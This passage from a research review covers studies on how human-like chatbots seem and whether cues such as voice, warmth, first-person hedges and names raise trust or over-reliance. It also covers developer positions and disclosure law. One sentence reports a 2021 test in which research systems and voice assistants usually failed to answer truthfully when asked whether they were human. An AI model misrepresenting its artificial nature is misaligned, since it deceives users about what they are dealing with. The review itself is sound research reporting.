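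Some researchers now pursue human-likeness as a goal in itself. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) trains a chat model to converse more like a person, and finds that even a model that writes short, natural messages stops being convincing when it loses track of earlier facts. *AnthroDial* (2026) contrasts its approach with studies like that of Ibrahim and colleagues, which measure anthropomorphism but do not address how to develop models into "human-like social agents".

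*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found that when people compared actual replies, the ones they preferred sounded slightly less human than the ones they rejected. This was true across several large collections of compared replies, with a gap of 4% in the collection where it was widest. The paper measures how human a text sounds by using GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate the probability that the text follows "he said" or "she said" and the probability that it follows "it said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is above zero for "Hello!" and below zero for computer code.

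This need not contradict the 76.2%, because a person may want a friendlier chatbot in general and still prefer the reply without "Happy to help!" when asking about code. Less human-sounding replies also tended to give more information in fewer words, so people may have been choosing them for their information rather than their tone.

Developers have begun to publish their positions. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by Joanne Jang of OpenAI, sets out the aim of "warmth without selfhood". Jang does not think science can settle whether a model is conscious without clear, falsifiable tests, so the company prioritizes how conscious it seems to users. In practice, the aim would mean keeping relationship-building cues and dropping claims to a personal life, which is close to the pattern Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024. But warmth is also a human-like cue, and Jang accepts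 that people who are certain an AI is not conscious can still become deeply attached to it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an 18 August update to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The update clarified which relational interactions are appropriate with teenagers and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic leaves the nature of its model Claude more open. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behavior it intends for Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that the document allows for the possibility that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". The document refers to Claude as "it", but ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean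 for the future of Claude* quotes the explanation that Anthropic uses the word "in a special sense, reflecting the new kind of entity that Claude is", and that Claude may come to prefer something else.

This is close to the kind of description *Mirages* advises against, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to think such descriptions influence users. The two sides disagree because Abercrombie and colleagues treat it as settled that dialogue systems have no thoughts or empathy, whereas Anthropic writes that it does not fully understand what Claude is. If it is an open question whether a system has an inner life, a system that flatly denies having one could mislead users too.

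### Making systems sound less human

Making a dialogue system seem less human takes more than deleting the word "I". In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people in the United States to rewrite systems' outputs so that they seemed less human. From these edits and earlier research, the team listed 28 kinds of change, such as cutting apologies, advice or follow-up questions. About 80% of the examples contained behaviour that at least one participant saw as human-like.

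Participants sometimes made opposite edits. Some removed expressions of doubt because doubt suggests a mind, while others added them so that the system would not seem to hold a firm opinion. One output claimed that the system had been a teenager from 2008 to 2012. A participant changed this to "a young AI", which correctly identifies the speaker as an AI but keeps the invented past. The researchers did not test whether any of the edits change how users see a system. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to outputs, only five tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

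Retraining a model can make many such changes at once. *HumT DumT* further trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs of replies, chosen because people had preferred the less human-sounding reply in each. The retrained model sounded less human by the paper's measure. It also did better than the original on a standard benchmark, though worse on the part that covers casual chat. When people compared the two models' replies to 500 prompts, they preferred the retrained model's reply 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. The retraining therefore did not clearly reduce user satisfaction, at least for single replies. But the comparison did not measure whether people attributed less of a mind to the retrained model or relied on it less.

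Disclosure is a simpler remedy, and California passed a law requiring it in 2018. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, the law forbids bots to mislead people about their artificial identity in commercial transactions or to influence an election. Compliance may be difficult, because a 2021 test they cite found that research systems and commercial voice assistants usually failed to answer truthfully when users asked whether they were human. Disclosure also doesn't always stop people from seeing a system as humanlike, as Lemoine's case showed. The first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggests that this is common, since most participants rated the chatbot humanlike despite knowing what it was.

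## Does a more human-like system win more trust than it deserves?

To test whether human-like cues cause over-reliance, a researcher has to vary the cues, keep accuracy the same, and count how much wrong advice people act on. For example, the researcher could build a plain version of Anna, the pharmacy's chat assistant, without the name, the "I" and the sympathy. Customers would be assigned to one version at random, and both versions would give the same 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. If Anna's customers act on 12 of the wrong answers and the plain version's customers act on 8, the cues have caused over-reliance.

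Asking customers how much they trust Anna is easier, but it cannot replace the count, because somebody can report high trust and still check every answer. Higher trust can also be an improvement if people trusted the system too little before, so it helps to count the good advice they reject too. If Anna's customers also accept 78 of the 80 right answers and the others accept only 60, customers may be better off with Anna despite the over-reliance.

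### Repetition, voice and warmth

*Mirages*, by Abercrombie and colleagues, argues that human-like language wins trust. It relies on a study of question-answering systems, *The Dangers of trusting Stochastic Parrots*, by Chiesurin, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2023). People in that study preferred and trusted systems that repeated the user's own words, which was also ELIZA's main technique. But they disliked systems that used pronouns or left out words that the listener could fill in, though people do both in conversation. The study therefore supports the claim for repeating the user's words, but not for human-like language in general. The danger that worried Chiesurin and colleagues is still real, because a system can echo the question in an answer that its source does not support.

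A voice also seems to increase trust. In an earlier experiment, people who "drove" a self-driving car trusted it more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested similar cues with 2,165 US adults and a program presented as a language model. Participants clicked to ask 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same prepared answers, and some also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

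Participants who heard the voice rated the system as slightly more human-like, by less than one point out of 25, and its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and were generally no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication but lowered them for answers about careers, and human-likeness does not easily explain this difference.

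The answers were identical, so the voice changed how accurate they seemed but not how accurate they were, which meets two of the three requirements. But Cohn and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers people accepted, so the voice may not have made anyone's judgment worse. If the prepared answers were all correct, the higher ratings were closer to the truth.

In the same study, people who rated the system as more human-like also trusted it more. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because competence was one of the five ratings in the human-likeness score, and people tend to trust what they consider competent.

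*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of the same cues across four generations, with 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78. Speech made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, similarly in every generation, while the use of "I" had no consistent effect. Participants aged 18 to 26 trusted the system least and were more likely to say they would verify its answers about cooking, but the oldest group was more likely to say they would verify answers about medication and health disorders.

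Warmth has a clearer effect on stated trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people, mostly of student age, talk with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence separately, each at three levels. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised trust by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in competence raised it by 2.31.

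Competence produced the biggest gain in trust but had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed, whereas warmth raised the rating of how human it seemed by 1.31. The other 57 participants talked with chatbots that varied in empathy. Instructing the chatbot to show that it understood their feelings made it seem more human and raised trust by 0.50. Instructing it to share their feelings also made it seem more human but did not raise trust, so a chatbot can seem more human without becoming more trusted.

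Nearly all of the effect of warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so participants may have been penalizing a cold chatbot more than rewarding a friendly one. The instructions also changed the content of the replies, so the warmer replies may have been more helpful, and participants did rate the warmer versions as more competent. Kadambi and colleagues therefore did not hold accuracy constant, and they measured only self-reported trust.

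### More human-like but no more trusted

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no general effect in their second study, an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. They gave some participants a version of GPT-4o with a human emoji, a local first name such as Alex, varying response times and casual language. Others got a version with a robot emoji and a steady, neutral style. They also instructed the chatbot to be either warm and curious about the user or mainly factual, making four versions.

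On a five-point scale, participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least human-like one. They also sent it more messages, with a difference of d = 0.25, or a quarter of the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, exchangeable for money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The game tripled what they sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. A participant who sent 40 points kept 60, and came out ahead only if the chatbot returned more than 40 of the 120 it had received. Participants sent almost the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.2 or more. Stated trust did not rise overall either.

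Participants did not see the more human-like versions as more intelligent or competent, which may be why trust stayed the same. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that human-likeness raises trust only when people also see competence and a shared purpose. Kadambi and colleagues' results do not support this, since they found no sign that the effect of warmth depended on how competent the chatbot was. But with only 58 people, they could easily have missed it.

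The overall average may also hide opposite effects in different countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions, but Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the human-like appearance and style without the warmth. These comparisons were exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. The researchers estimated effects on six outcomes for three versions in six countries, or 108 effects, and about five would look significant by chance alone. The Brazilian and Japanese results need to be replicated before anyone bases a chatbot's design on them.

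A game about money also tests whether people expect the chatbot to be generous, which is different from expecting its answers to be right. The researchers had told players that the AI aimed to maximize its own points, so a friendly manner gave them little reason to expect a good return. Participants made only brief small talk by text before the game, and all four versions ran on the same model. The experiment is good evidence that making a chatbot more human-like does not automatically raise trust, but it is weaker evidence about how much people would trust a talking assistant's advice on whether to take a pill.

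### Who takes a chatbot's advice?

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured how people used advice they believed came from ChatGPT. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw the advice and could change their choice. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, so it was about as accurate as the new participants' own guesses.

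On average, participants had 25.1 of the 40 answers right before they saw any advice. The advice conflicted with their first answer on about 15 questions, and they switched on about 9 of those, which left them with 25.2 right answers. Each question had only two possible answers, so every switch either corrected a mistake or created one. Since the average score barely changed, about half the switches must have been harmful, which means the average participant gave up a right answer for a wrong one four or five times.

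This reliance gained participants almost nothing, but it was not obviously foolish. When the advice conflicted with a participant's answer, it was right about half the time. The average participant would have had 25.1 right answers by rejecting all of the advice and 25.0 by accepting all of it. Participants got no feedback on whether the advice was correct, and they switched about as often in the second half of the task as in the first. The real ChatGPT may well know more about populations than the average person. If so, participants' trust would have been better placed in the real system than in its stand-in.

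The example does not show what caused the reliance, because no human-like cue varied: every participant got advice under the same name and in the same format. Colombatto and colleagues compared people who held different beliefs about ChatGPT. Participants rated how capable it was of 20 mental states, from memory and planning to guilt and happiness. Those who attributed more intelligence to it took more of its advice, while those who attributed more capacity for experience to it took slightly less.

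People who were more inclined to believe ChatGPT is conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the correlation between this belief and actually taking advice was −0.10, and the researchers found strong evidence against a positive relationship. If they had only asked people about trust, they might have concluded that seeing a mind in ChatGPT leads people to follow its advice. People who often used companion apps such as Replika were also more inclined to see ChatGPT as conscious, yet they took less of its advice.

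These are correlations, so they cannot show that changing a belief would change behaviour. People who already find ChatGPT useful may both call it intelligent and follow its advice. The researchers also note that apparent feelings may matter more when someone asks about a relationship or their mental health than when they ask about the population of Colombia. They cite earlier evidence that people are slower to lose trust in a human-like agent after seeing it make mistakes. The task was short and gave no feedback on the advice, so it could not test this properly.

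### Sounding human while sounding unsure

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closest to the pharmacy test in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory, and let them use any source they liked. One group got no help from an AI. The others saw answers from an invented "AI system A", which was wrong on four of the eight.

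For some participants, half of the system's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For others, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the system's answer | Answered correctly | Human-likeness rating (1–5) | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
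|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.07 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.00 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.13 | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

People in the group without AI answers reached the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time on their own. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

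*Mirages* lists expressions of doubt among the human-like cues, but here they did not make the system seem more human, and the first-person ones reduced over-reliance. People who saw first-person hedges did about as well on the unhedged answers (73.6% correct) as on the hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges may have made them warier of the whole system. These people were also less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave such hedges out.

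Kim and colleagues held accuracy constant and analyzed right and wrong answers separately. The study's weak point is that its cue, "I'm not sure," expresses doubt as well as sounding human. Comparing the two kinds of hedge comes closer to isolating the effect of sounding human, and agreement did not differ significantly between them.

Even when a system always writes "I", how confident it sounds can greatly affect how much people rely on its answers. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% with "I am certain it's". Advice about using the first person is therefore incomplete unless it also covers how confident the system sounds.

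Describing a system in human terms does not necessarily raise trust either, even though the companion video that Chen and colleagues tested led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models. An earlier study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), examined trust using two descriptions of each of 16 invented products, such as a tutoring program and a skin-diagnosis tool. One description used human terms, such as saying that the product knows, decides or tells, and the other avoided them. The 954 participants chose between pairs of similar products, only one of which was described in human terms.

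When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the one described in human terms 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a difference small enough to be chance. But human terms did make participants more likely to choose the recommendation systems and personal assistants. They also made participants more likely to choose one legal product, JurisDecide, and less likely to choose another, Judy. However, participants had to pick a product from every pair even if they trusted neither, and some said they chose the one that would do less damage if it failed.
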